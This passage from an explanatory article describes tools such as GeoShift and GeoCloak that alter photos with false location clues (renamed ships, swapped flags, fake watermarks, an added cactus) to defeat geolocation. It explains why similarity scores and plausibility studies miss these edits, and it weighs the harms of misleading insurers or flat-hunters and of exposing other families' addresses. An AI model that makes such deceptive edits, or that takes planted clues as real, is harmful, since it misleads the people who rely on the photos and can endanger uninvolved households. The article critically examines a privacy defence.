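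In one example from *Not Where You Think*, GeoShift edits a photo of a tall ship in San Diego. It renames the ship from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaces the American flag with an Australian one, changes "California" to "Australia" in the text, and adds a faint watermark with "Sydney" and a date. Wu's GeoCloak moved the apparent location of a Namibian landscape to Arizona by adding a small cactus.

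Image-quality measures barely detect such changes. GeoShift's photos had an average similarity of 0.979 to the originals, where 1 means identical, because most of each picture was unchanged. Xu and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether photos looked physically plausible, not whether they were geographically correct, so a convincing fake would pass both their test and the similarity measure.

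Adding a false clue, such as a fake shop sign, thus protects more reliably than removing a clue or perturbing the pixels, but it also makes the photo less truthful. As with inpainting, this may not matter in a holiday snap, but it could mislead an insurer or someone looking for a flat.

A false clue can also expose somebody else. In the kitchen photo, GeoCloak would probably alter the parcel label, which is small and highly revealing. If the image generator replaced the address with another real one, a stranger looking for the girl could go to another family's home.
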